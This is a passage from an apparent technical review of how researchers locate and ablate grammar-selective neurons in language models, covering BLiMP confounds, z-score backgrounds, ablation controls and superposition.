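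The two remaining subject–verb sets put another noun between subject and verb, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "\*A sketch of lights don't appear". These sets reveal units that compare the verb with the nearest noun. Such a unit detects a mismatch between "lights" and the correct verb, so its response difference has the opposite sign from the one it has when subject and verb are adjacent. But the subject is the leftmost noun in all six sets, so detecting a unit that compares the verb with the leftmost noun would require other sentences, such as "Near the lights, the author laughs".

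The grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence can differ in their number of tokens, which can produce a response difference in studies that average over tokens. Warstadt and colleagues matched sentence length by counting entries in their vocabulary, where "visit" and "drop by" are one entry each. A model's tokenizer may also split one form of a word into more pieces than another. Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 at the first token and 0 everywhere else. Its average is 0.6 in a five-token sentence and 0.5 in a six-token one, so it has a response difference of 0.1 even though it does not respond to the part of the sentence that differs. If the ungrammatical sentence is usually longer, the unit will look sensitive to grammar.

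Reading only the last token avoids the averaging problem, and in most sets that token is the same full stop in both sentences. One set, however, contrasts "Should Monica ever grin?" with "\*Monica should ever grin." Any unit that distinguishes a question mark from a full stop can separate these pairs, so high consistency on this set is not evidence that a unit responds to grammar.

Even when the last token is the same, the changed word may be near it or far from it. In "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Many girls insulted themselves", the changed word comes right before the full stop, so units that respond to recent words are more likely to respond to the change in these sets than in sets where it comes earlier. This could explain some of the overlap between different kinds of agreement. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports results separately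 for the critical and the final part of the sentence. Reporting unit scores this way would help show how much they depend on position.

Better test sentences can reduce several of these problems at once. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* varied the words that trigger a rule and the words the model had to predict. It also included a non-grammatical control, in which the model linked a capital city to its country across a similar distance, and tested its results on sentences with entirely different vocabulary. Activation patching gave consistent results on the new vocabulary, but those of a method that requires training varied considerably. Computing a selectivity score doesn't involve training a classifier, but choosing the best units from thousands can also overfit to the test sentences, so new vocabulary would be a useful check here too.

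### Swapping words without breaking the grammar

Ungrammatical words are usually unexpected. After "The author", a good model gives "laugh" a low probability, so a neuron that responds to any surprising word will seem to detect agreement errors. It would also respond to "evaporates" in "The author evaporates", which is strange but grammatical.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether their agreement units respond to word changes in general. They took grammatical BLiMP sentences and replaced the first noun with another noun, or the verb with another verb. The new word had to be within three characters of the original in length and within a factor of ten in frequency (one unit on the Zipf scale). They took 15 noun pairs and 15 verb pairs based on each of the 67 sets, about 1,000 of each kind, and checked by hand that the substitutions hadn't introduced grammatical errors. Then they ran the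 localiser with the original sentences in place of the grammatical ones and the altered sentences in place of the ungrammatical ones.

On average, the agreement units overlapped by 13.33% with the units selected this way. The overlap would be much higher if the agreement units were just the units that respond most to any changed word, so this rules out the simplest alternative explanation. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the units mainly capture grammatical distinctions, not differences in meaning.

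The comparison with other overlaps is less reassuring:

| Units for agreement compared with units for | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Other kinds of agreement | 15.26% to 23.17% |
| Swapped nouns and verbs | 13.33% |
| Rules other than agreement | 5.72% to 8.23% |
| Random selection | 1% |

Agreement units overlap more with units for harmless word swaps than with units for other grammatical rules. The lowest overlap between different kinds of agreement is only about two percentage points higher than the overlap with word swaps. So much of what agreement types share could be a response to changed or unexpected words.

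The control may also underestimate this part because its pairs come from all 67 templates, while each agreement set uses only one. A unit that responds to unexpected nouns only in the determiner–noun template might respond to too few of the mixed pairs to be selected. A stricter test would swap words within each agreement set separately, with 1,000 pairs per set.

Other evidence suggests that responses to violations are often not specific to grammar. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) looked for internal features that respond more to rule-breaking sentences, using 13 BLiMP phenomena and six models. To count as a violation feature, a feature had to influence how the model processes violations, leave its processing of well-formed sentences stable, and affect violations more than well-formed sentences. Features generally met the first condition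 but often failed the other two, because many encoded a text's general fluency.

### How the background changes the result

Whether a unit counts as selective also depends on which phenomena are in its background distribution. If they include several kinds of agreement, a unit that responds to all of these kinds gets a low z-score on each.

Sixteen of BLiMP's 67 sets test agreement, six of them between subjects and verbs. The following example compares the z-scores of three invented units on one subject–verb set. The general agreement unit scores 0.8 on all 16 agreement sets, the subject–verb unit scores 0.8 on only the six subject–verb sets, and the single-set unit scores 0.4 on only the set being compared. Each unit's scores on the remaining sets average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

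| Unit | Score on the set | z against all 66 other sets | z against the 61 sets outside subject–verb agreement | z against the 51 sets outside agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agreement unit | 0.8 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 7.00 |
| Subject–verb unit | 0.8 | 3.10 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Single-set unit | 0.4 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Against all 66 other sets, the general agreement unit falls below the usual threshold of 2, while the single-set unit passes with half the score. The general unit's 15 other high scores raise its background mean to 0.26 and standard deviation to 0.31, so z = (0.8 − 0.26)/0.31, or about 1.77 using unrounded values. The unit passes if the other subject–verb sets are left out of the background, and its z-score becomes very high if all agreement sets are left out.

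Treating whole categories as phenomena changes the result again. If three of the 13 phenomena that Duan and colleagues count are kinds of agreement, the general agreement unit passes with a z-score of 2.11. That score would fall to 1.75 if the background included the phenomenon being tested.

The z-score favors narrow units because it compares a unit's score on one phenomenon with its scores on others, so finding many such units does not show that a model handles each rule separately. Kryvosheieva and colleagues could find units shared by several kinds of agreement because they did not make this comparison when selecting units. A z-score threshold could have removed many of those shared units. It would be more informative to report separate z-scores against other sets for the same rule, other kinds of agreement, and rules unrelated to agreement. A unit that stands out only against the unrelated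 rules is probably a general agreement unit.

### BLiMP as a sample of grammar

BLiMP as a whole is not a neutral background, because its mix of phenomena reflects what linguists could express in templates. Agreement makes up almost a quarter of the sets, partly because it is easy to break by changing one word. Graichen and colleagues note that BLiMP covers only a limited part of English syntax and concentrates on cases that fit readily into minimal pairs. It also combines quite different cases into scores that weight them equally. These limits matter for the whole field, since 29 of the 42 benchmark-based studies in their review used BLiMP.

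BLiMP's categories can be narrower than their names imply. Its two ellipsis sets test only special cases of leaving out part of a noun phrase, as in "Brad passed one big museum and Eva passed several", because most other kinds of ellipsis would make the two sentences in a pair differ in length. Graichen and colleagues suggest that violations in these special cases may be unusually easy to detect. A unit selected on these sets may therefore not respond to ellipsis in a sentence such as "She can play the violin, and he can too". The binding sets cover rules for reflexives such as "himself" but not all the rules for pronouns and names.

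Some rules need more than two sentences to test properly. An island violation, for instance, requires both an island (a phrase that no part can leave) and an attempt to move something out of it. Warstadt and colleagues recommend varying these separately, which gives four versions of each sentence. Researchers could measure how much movement changes a unit's activation in sentences with an island, then subtract the change in sentences without one. A unit that responds to movement alone, or to the presence of an island alone, would score zero, so only units that respond to the combination would have nonzero scores.

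## Does the model use the neurons that the scores select?

Removing the units that a grammar score selects usually harms a model's grammar more than removing the same number of random units. This difference varies widely between models, and it shrinks when researchers remove more units or replace their activations with an average instead of zero. Few experiments have checked whether the removal also harms abilities unrelated to the rule, so it is often unclear how much of the loss is specific to grammar.

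### Encoded and used information

Around 2020, researchers usually ranked units with a probe, a small classifier trained to identify a property such as tense from a model's activations. They checked the ranking by measuring how well the same probe could identify the property from only the highest-ranked units. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identified two problems with this practice. The result depends on the quality of the probe as well as the quality of the ranking. It also measures what information the units encode without testing whether the model uses that information.

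They compared three rankings of the 768 units that represent each word in a layer of multilingual BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides:

- The first trains a linear probe and ranks units by the size of their weights in it.
- The second uses a probe that assumes normally distributed activations. It adds one unit at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the probe.
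- The third needs no probe. It ranks units by the difference between their average activations for, say, singular and plural words. For a property with two values, this is the size of the numerator of a t-statistic, without the division by the noise.

To separate the effect of the probe from that of the ranking, Antverg and Belinkov tested each of the two probes with all three rankings, their reversals and a random ranking, across 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In about half of the combinations, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own, partly because the second probe tended to memorise which words had which label. Selectivity scores avoid this pitfall because they come directly from the activations, but the second pitfall applies fully to them.

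To find out which units the model uses, the researchers changed the top-ranked units and looked at the words the model then predicted. A successful change to tense would turn "makes" into "made", but not into "make" or "prepared". Setting units to zero had little effect. In most cases, the researchers could remove about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output. The wrong predictions were mostly common words or punctuation. The task may partly explain the small effect, since the model could see the words it had to predict and only needed to reproduce them.

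Shifting the units worked much better than setting them to zero. Antverg and Belinkov moved each unit in the direction of its average for the other value of the property, with larger steps for higher-ranked units. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 units with the largest difference in averages produced the right word in the wrong gender in 37% of predictions. Another 12% were wrong in some other way. Setting the same 50 units to zero produced no gender errors and changed only 1% of predictions.

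The ranking without a probe was usually the worst of the three by probe accuracy, but the best in most of these interventions. In the last layer, for example, modifying 80 units selected by this ranking changed the grammatical number of Spanish words in 40% of predictions, while modifying 150 units from the linear ranking changed it in 23%. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

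However, the comparison favours the ranking without a probe. Each shift is proportional to the difference in averages, so choosing the units with the largest differences also produces the largest total shift. The shifts were also extreme. If the top-ranked unit averages 1 for masculine words and 2 for feminine ones, the method moves it from 1 to 9. The experiment therefore shows that these units can control a word's gender, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally uses them to do so.

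Later work found a similar gap in models that are better at grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 32 models to recover which word in a sentence depends on which other word, then tested whether models with more accurate probes also did better on BLiMP. Probe accuracy did not significantly predict overall BLiMP accuracy for any of the three types of probe, and the best type explained only about 5% of the variation between models. For subject–verb agreement, the relationship was slightly negative and far from significant.

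Two of the probes did predict accuracy on anaphor agreement. But a control probe, which learned only how similar words are regardless of context, was also strongly correlated with accuracy on irregular forms, so a single correlation could easily be a coincidence. With 32 models, the study could have missed a modest relationship, and a model may be able to choose the right verb without representing the structure of the whole sentence. Agarwal and colleagues did not change any activations, so they could show that recoverable structure fails to predict performance, but not which information the models use instead.

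### What a rise in perplexity shows

Duan and colleagues set the units selected by their neuron-level score to zero. In GPT-2, this raised perplexity on grammatical BLiMP sentences by an average of 631, while removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. In Pythia-2.8B, the difference in perplexity between removing selected units and removing random units was 16,414. They conclude that the selected units are "functionally necessary for accurate syntactic predictions".

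Perplexity on grammatical sentences cannot show whether an ablation has damaged a model's grammar, because it can rise greatly without any such damage. The perplexity of a sentence with n tokens is the nth root of one divided by the sentence's probability. Suppose a model gives a five-token grammatical sentence a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and its ungrammatical partner 10⁻¹². The perplexity of the grammatical sentence is 100. If an ablation lowers the probabilities to 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻²², that perplexity rises to 10,000. The model has become much worse at predicting text, but it still assigns the grammatical sentence 100 times the probability of its partner, so its score on the pair is unchanged.

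The large increases in perplexity suggest that the damage extends far beyond subject–verb agreement. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,257. Pythia's vocabulary is about as large. An average increase of 16,414 means that on some sentences the damaged model must predict about as badly as random guessing, or worse.

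The reported statistics also imply that a minority of sentences account for most of the increase in perplexity. For GPT-2, a t-statistic of 43.92 over 67,000 sentences gives a standard deviation of about 3,700, nearly six times the mean. For Pythia, the standard deviation is about 60,500. Averaging the logarithm of perplexity would prevent a few sentences with very large increases from dominating the result.

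The test has 66,999 degrees of freedom, one less than the number of pairs in BLiMP. So Duan and colleagues apparently tested the ablation on every pair, including those they had used to select the units. Reusing sentences this way can exaggerate an effect, since some units score highly only because of quirks in those sentences. The reuse probably matters less here than it would for accuracy, because the selection did not use perplexity. But the experiment does not show how removing the units would affect the model on new sentences.

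The random units may also be a poor comparison. If the units were selected by the contribution score, they would tend to have large activations, and setting a large activation to zero changes the residual stream more than zeroing a small one. Most random units would have smaller activations, so removing them would do less harm even if neither group had a special role in grammar.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

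Kryvosheieva and colleagues designed a better test. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs, they selected units with half of the pairs and measured accuracy on the other half. An overall decline in the model's predictions affects this accuracy only if it changes which sentence of a pair gets the higher probability.

The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, across seven models. The first column gives the share of units removed.

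| Removed | Replaced with | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% | Average | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

Removing the 0.5% or 1% of units that the localiser selected did four to six times as much damage as removing random units. At 5%, removing the selected units did only slightly more damage. Removing that many units at random already does serious damage, and the larger selection also includes units with weaker responses. The evidence that the localiser identifies important units is therefore strongest for small selections.

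The effect also varies widely between models. Removing the top 1% of units lowered accuracy by 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but by only 0.76 in DeepSeek. The other four models lost between 3.92 and 5.54 points. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop is 3.9 points. In DeepSeek, the localiser selects units that respond consistently to grammar, but the model hardly needs them to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

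Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared grammatical phenomena. They found no significant relationship between how much a phenomenon's units overlapped across the two halves of the data and how much harm ablating them did. If a consistent response were a sign of importance, ablation should have done more harm where the overlap was greater.

Replacing activations with an average instead of zero reduced the gap between selected and random units by about two thirds, almost entirely because ablating random units did more harm. In five of the models, the average activations were so close to zero that the two kinds of ablation had nearly the same effect. The change must therefore come mainly from GPT2-XL and Gemma, where ablating random units would have to lower performance by about 14 points more than before to explain the new average across models.

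Such a large loss is odd, because replacing a unit's activation with its own average should normally do less damage than setting it to zero. The cause may be how the researchers calculated the averages. They used activations at the last token, and their description doesn't specify whether each unit received its own average or all units received the same one. A value shared by all units, or one typical only of a full stop, could be quite abnormal for a unit elsewhere in the sentence. The test is worth repeating with a separate average for each unit, taken over all positions.

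Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not report how removing the units for one phenomenon affected the model's performance on the other phenomena or on tasks unrelated to grammar. A fall in accuracy on subject–verb agreement could mean that the model has lost that rule or that it has become worse at processing sentences in general.

### Specific and general damage side by side

Zeng and colleagues made such a comparison in their multilingual experiment. They selected neurons by contribution scores on Bible verses but measured perplexity on BBC news articles, so fitting the wording of the Bible would not have been enough to produce a good result.

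The table shows how much perplexity rose in BLOOM when the researchers deactivated the neurons for one language. The last column gives the smallest and largest increases among the other eight languages.

| Deactivated neurons | Number | Increase in that language | Increase in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 14,040 | 20% | 1–2% |
| English | 15,935 | 22% | 3–5% |
| Indonesian | 15,201 | 1,498% | 3–6% |
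| Hindi | 22,285 | 220% | 6–12% |
| Vietnamese | 45,758 | 83% | 14–18% |
| Arabic | 46,313 | 309% | 47–109% |
| Random | 49,152 | – | 10–13% in all nine |

The Indonesian neurons are clearly specialised. Removing them multiplied the model's perplexity on Indonesian by about 16, but harmed its performance on the other languages less than random ablation did. The French neurons are just as clearly specialised. Removing them had the same pattern of effects, but it harmed French much less than removing the Indonesian neurons harmed Indonesian.

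Removing the Arabic neurons severely impaired the model in every language. Perplexity rose by 55% in English and 109% in Hindi, whereas removing a slightly larger number of random neurons raised it by no more than 13%. The score evidently selected some neurons that are important for Arabic because they are important for language in general. Zeng and colleagues write that other languages remained almost unaffected, which is true of most of the sets but not of the Arabic set.

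If they had tested only Arabic, the 309% increase, compared with 12% for random neurons, would have looked like strong evidence for a specialised group. Most ablation experiments on grammar have this form. A table with BLiMP's 67 sets as both rows and columns would show which selections resemble the Indonesian neurons and which resemble the Arabic ones. It would be especially informative for agreement, where the selections overlap, so removing neurons for determiner–noun agreement should harm subject–verb agreement somewhat but leave island effects mostly intact.

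### Strong responses and important neurons

The localiser failed completely when Jamaa and colleagues used it to select units for mathematics and for theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs. They studied 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. To find theory-of-mind units, they compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they compared sums using numbers between 100 and 200 with sums using numbers up to 20. They then removed the top 1% of units and compared the damage with that from removing random units and from removing units they call the "bottom" or "low-activation" group.

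The top units were no more important than the controls, and on one mathematics benchmark the bottom units mattered more. But the bottom group is not a neutral control, because it contains the units with the lowest t-values, which respond least to hard sums relative to easy ones. Many of these values are probably strongly negative, meaning that the units are more active on easy sums than on hard ones. Such units could well contribute to arithmetic, so removing them could well harm mathematics. Units with t-values near zero would be a better choice for a group that does not respond.

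It is harder to dismiss the finding that, on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units selected for mathematics reduced performance more than removing those selected for theory of mind. The localiser therefore did not separate the two abilities. The stimuli may partly explain this, since there were only ten stories per condition, and the hard and easy sums differed in the length of the numbers as well as in difficulty. BLiMP's 1,000 closely matched pairs per set are much better in both respects.

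Another way to choose neurons is to estimate how much each one affects the output. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares this method with one based on activation, using feedforward neurons for Chinese and English in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The first method multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that activation would change the model's loss. The second compares how active the neuron is in the two languages.

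With the gradient method, removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. Removing the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. Wu and colleagues also tried the activation method in nine of the models, and the result was significant in seven for each language. The asymmetry therefore disappeared with this method, although they describe it as reversed.

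Whether researchers find separate English neurons in a model depends on the method they use. Neither method is clearly better. The gradient method was more reliable for Chinese, but the activation method did well for both languages, which shows that neurons that respond strongly are often important too. The tests used only 12 sentences per language, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

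The same study found that a neuron can respond very selectively to a concept without being able to make the model write about it. When Wu and colleagues held the most selective neuron for a concept at a fixed value, the model's text got worse but did not turn to that concept. Adding a direction that involves many units did change the topic. For example, adding the direction for Paris put a Parisian street and a view of the Eiffel Tower into a story about a woman drinking her morning coffee.

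A few neurons can strongly influence the output if they are chosen for their effect on it. In *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-2-XL continues sentences such as "Gary scared Anna because", where people expect "he", and "Gary feared Anna because", where they expect "she". The researchers calculated how much each neuron raised the score of the expected pronoun relative to the other. They used half of the sentences to choose neurons and the other half to test them.

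The model's average preference for the expected pronoun was 0.60 in logits, the scores it converts into probabilities. Removing the top 5 neurons reduced this preference to 0.24, and removing the top 50 reduced it to 0.04. Removing 50 random neurons only reduced it to 0.57. Doubling the activations of the top 50 raised it to 3.47. In the same model, Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed 768 units and lowered accuracy on BLiMP by only about four points. The two results are not directly comparable, since the tasks and measures differ and the pronoun test had only 32 items. But they fit the pattern that a neuron's effect on the output is a better guide to its importance than how strongly it responds.

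### Changing probabilities without changing the choice

Even neurons that researchers choose for their influence may not determine whether a model gets the grammar right. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested other researchers' method for finding "knowledge neurons", a handful of feedforward neurons that supposedly store a fact. They applied it to determiner–noun agreement in BERT, using BLiMP sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" with the determiner left out.

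The method increases a neuron's activation gradually from zero to its normal value and adds up the effect on the probability of the correct word. It keeps the two to five neurons that have large effects in most sentences. For "this" and "that", one neuron in the second-to-last layer stood out, and for "these" and "those", a different neuron one layer earlier. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every combination of a plural determiner and a noun, and never for a combination with a singular determiner.

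When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, all plural determiners became less probable before plural nouns, and most singular determiners became more probable. The plural determiners included "both" and "several", which they had not used to find the neuron. By most standards, this shows that the model uses the neuron for grammatical number. Yet suppressing the number neurons lowered BERT's accuracy on this BLiMP set only from 100% to 94.8%, and on three related sets by only 2 to 2.7 points.

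These results are compatible because accuracy depends only on which word is more probable. Suppose BERT gives "those" a probability of 30% and "that" 0.1%. If an ablation changes these to 10% and 0.2%, the ratio between them falls from 300 to 50. This is a large effect, but "those" is still more probable. Niu and colleagues conclude that the rest of the model determines the final output. Other neurons may carry the same information, in which case removing one or two cannot eliminate it.

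The plural neuron also affected words that have no grammatical number, which a test with determiners alone would not have shown. Suppressing it made "scattered" less probable. "Scattered" occurs more often before plural nouns, but "scattered rioting" is also grammatical. Niu and colleagues argue that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar.

Their results are a reason to report probabilities as well as accuracy. If ablating a neuron changes the difference in log probability between the two sentences, the neuron contributes to the model's choice between them, even if accuracy stays the same. If accuracy falls too, the model needs that contribution to choose correctly for at least some sentences.

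### Controls for an ablation experiment

None of these experiments includes every control needed to show that selected units have a specific role:

| Study | Separate test items | Random units | Other abilities tested | Change to activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues (2025) | Apparently not | Same number | No | Zero |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Yes, from the same templates | Same number, 4 selections | No | Zero and average |
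| Zeng and colleagues | Yes, a different kind of text | 10% of neurons | Eight other languages | Deactivation |
| Jamaa and colleagues | Yes | Same number, 15 selections | Theory of mind, for the mathematics units | Zero |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Same number | One other language | Zero |
| Duan, Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Same number | No | Zero and doubling |

Neurons look more selective on the sentences used to select them than on new ones. In one of Wu and colleagues' models, the most selective neurons' averages for two groups of text were about 6 standard deviations apart on the selection sentences and about 2 apart on new ones. Selecting neurons on half of each BLiMP set and testing them on the other half removes this advantage, but sentences from outside BLiMP's templates would be a stricter test.

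The random units used for comparison should match the selected ones in number, layer and typical activation size, since all three affect how much damage an ablation does. Researchers also need enough random selections. If the selected units were no different from random ones, they would do more harm than all N random selections with probability 1/(N + 1). Four selections therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.2 for any one model and phenomenon, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. Kryvosheieva and colleagues can still draw conclusions about the average because they repeated the comparison over seven models and 67 phenomena.

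**Unrelated abilities.** Ablating the selected neurons should harm the target phenomenon more than other phenomena, and more than tasks that don't depend on grammar. Ideally, researchers select neurons for two abilities, ablate each group separately, and measure both abilities each time. They should report the two results separately, because their sum can mislead. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 9.8 more than the loss on English. But removing the English neurons also raised the loss on Chinese more, by 0.7, whereas removing neurons specialised for English would raise the loss on English more. The sum is still 9.8 − 0.7 = 9.1, which looks like strong evidence that both groups are specialised.

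A control that raises perplexity by the same amount, like the one Kong and colleagues used for negative pre-activations, can also help rule out general damage.

Comparing two kinds of ablation can show whether the model uses a unit's information about grammar. Suppose a unit's activation is 51 on grammatical sentences and 49 on ungrammatical ones. Setting it to zero changes it by about 50, which could disrupt later layers whether or not they use the difference between 49 and 51. Setting it to its average of 50 removes that difference while changing the activation by only 1. If setting it to zero does a lot of harm and setting it to the average does none, the model depends on the unit staying near its usual value but not on its information about grammar.

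Changing the unit's value from 51 to 49 is a more direct test, because 49 is the value that normally accompanies an error. If the model then treats a correct sentence more like an incorrect one, it uses the difference between the two values. If nothing changes, the model may still use the unit, because other units that carry the same information can outweigh it.

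## Why can one neuron respond to many unrelated things?

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The main explanation is superposition, in which a layer can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activity. A selectivity score can't rule out polysemanticity because it covers only the phenomena that researchers test. A neuron could be perfectly selective on BLiMP and still respond to chemical formulas, which BLiMP doesn't contain.

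### Mixed neurons in an agreement circuit

Arora and colleagues looked at which texts activate the Llama neurons in their circuit for sentence beginnings such as "The secretaries near the cars". They themselves examined the texts that most strongly activate the first three neurons in the table. A language model generated the descriptions of the other three.

| Neuron | Positive activations | Negative activations |
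|---|---|---|
| Layer 30, no. 11158 | English "it" | Various Russian nouns and pronouns |
| Layer 30, no. 13476 | The end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" | Plural verbs and nouns in other languages, such as German "werden" |
| Layer 29, no. 10537 | Before Dutch "zijn", a form of "to be" | Before English "'m" and Italian "siano", also forms of "to be" |
| Layer 19, no. 725 | Production processes in chemistry | French verbs such as "pourrait" ("could") |
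| Layer 25, no. 8600 | The word "Times" | Words that introduce lists or examples |
| Layer 31, no. 5187 | "There" and "Here" | "G" in text about train stations |

These neurons contribute to the model's choice of verb. Of all the neurons listed for the last noun before the verb, number 11158 had the largest estimated effect on the choice between "have" and "has". A search using only English sentences would not reveal its response to Russian.

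The automatic descriptions are rough. For the neuron that is negative for English plural subjects, the positive description is the presence of "podem" (Portuguese for "they can"), only one of the verb forms that activate it. The descriptions are also of neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the circuit comes from the base version. Some of the combinations in the table may therefore be less odd than they look.

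### Storing three features in two neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as whether the subject is plural. In superposition, a layer represents each feature as a direction, a pattern of activity over its neurons. These directions overlap, which lets the layer represent more features than it has neurons. In a layer with n neurons, at most n directions can be at right angles to each other, but the number that can be at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n.

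Suppose two neurons have to represent three features: a plural subject, a chemical formula and a web address. Let p, f and w be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. The neurons compute

neuron 1 = ReLU(p + f − w)

neuron 2 = ReLU(p − f + w)

and the next layer recovers the features as

plural subject = ReLU(neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1)

formula = ReLU(neuron 1 − neuron 2)

web address = ReLU(neuron 2 − neuron 1)

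| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered: plural subject | Recovered: formula | Recovered: web address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plural subject | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Formula | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Web address | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Formula and web address | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plural subject and formula | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Both neurons are polysemantic, since neuron 1 is active for plural subjects and formulas, and neuron 2 for plural subjects and web addresses. The layer still recovers every feature correctly when at most one is present. When a formula and a web address occur together, they cancel and the layer loses both, a kind of error called interference.

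Interference matters more when features often occur on the same token. If each of the three features were independently present on half of all tokens, two or more would occur together on 50% of tokens. That share would fall to 0.03% if each feature were present on only 1% of tokens. Superposition therefore works best for sparse features, which are absent from most tokens.

### The toy model

The numbers above are invented, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found a similar arrangement in a trained network in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The idea of superposition was older, and they aimed to demonstrate it clearly. They trained small networks to compress artificial features into a smaller layer and then reconstruct them. Each feature was either 0 or a random number between 0 and 1, and errors on more important features carried a higher penalty.

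One version had ten features and five neurons. The best networks used different codes depending on how often each feature was present:

| Feature present | How the best network used its five neurons |
|---|---|
| At least 50% of the time | One feature per neuron |
| 20% to 50% | The three most important features had their own neurons, and the next three shared the other two |
| 5% to 8% | Eight features shared all five neurons |
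| 4% or less | Each feature was a pair of neurons |

Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so the last code can represent all ten features. Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each one they show and kept the one with the smallest error, so a typical network may be less tidy.

In this toy model, the most important features were the last to share neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly predicts that rare features are natural candidates for superposition and that frequent ones need cleaner directions. If this holds in language models, grammatical number, which matters in most English sentences, is more likely to have dedicated neurons than a rarer rule such as the one for "ever".

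Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to calculate the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Many of these neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture of features. Looking only at the texts that activate a neuron most strongly can therefore make it seem more selective than it is.

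In another experiment, features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions, like the formula and the web address above. The Llama neuron that is positive for "it" and negative for Russian nouns fits this pattern, since no token can be both. The resemblance is only suggestive, because Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

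### Other causes of polysemanticity

A neuron could also respond to many unrelated things because its layer stores features in directions that don't line up with individual neurons, even if the layer has enough neurons for every feature. This kind of misalignment is especially likely for coordinates of the residual stream, because they can be rotated without changing the model's output.

Training can also mix features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues, who found that polysemanticity can arise by accident from noise in the neurons or from regularization, a training penalty that in this case favors sparse activity. Mixing caused by superposition should decrease if a layer has enough neurons for all its features, but accidental mixing could persist however many neurons there are.

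Third, a model may merge features that usually occur together. When the toy model had room for only one of two such features, it stored their combination and discarded the difference between them. A neuron for the combination would respond to either feature alone, so researchers might describe it as responding to two things.

Some neurons may also respond to a single property that people have no word for. The topics that activate such a neuron would seem unrelated only because we can't name what they share.

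### Why a high selectivity score is not enough

In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 would seem to respond only to plural subjects if the test contained no chemical formulas. Adding more grammatical phenomena to the background distribution wouldn't reveal its response to chemical formulas, because they have nothing to do with grammar.

Even a low rate of other responses can outweigh the grammatical ones in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron is active on 80% of tokens that show a phenomenon and 2% of all other tokens, and the phenomenon occurs on 0.5% of tokens. In 100,000 tokens of text, the numbers are:

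| Tokens | Number | Neuron active |
|---|---|---|
| With the phenomenon | 500 | 400 |
| Without it | 99,500 | 1,990 |

The neuron is active on 2,390 tokens, and only 400 of them, or 17%, show the phenomenon. If the neuron activated at the same rates in a test set where half the tokens show the phenomenon, that share would be 98%. The difference comes entirely from how common the phenomenon is in each set.

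The neuron's activation rate on other tokens would have to fall from 2% to 0.4% for half of its activations in ordinary text to coincide with the phenomenon, and to about 0.045% for 90% of them to do so. If a neuron is inactive on all of n independent tokens, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below 0.045% takes at least 6,700 tokens without the phenomenon. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the number needed in practice is higher.

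Given the 17% figure, it would be misleading to call the neuron a detector of the phenomenon, or to use its activity alone to find the phenomenon in ordinary text. The neuron can still be useful to the model, because later layers combine the outputs of many neurons, and a second neuron can resolve the ambiguity, as neuron 2 does in the example.

### An interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) met a version of this problem in an earlier model, BERT, when they tried to interpret units by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*). Their units were coordinates of the final layer's output at a special token that marks the start of the text, not feedforward neurons.

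Unit 221 seemed to have a clear meaning until the researchers changed the text:

- With questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs.
- With passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date.
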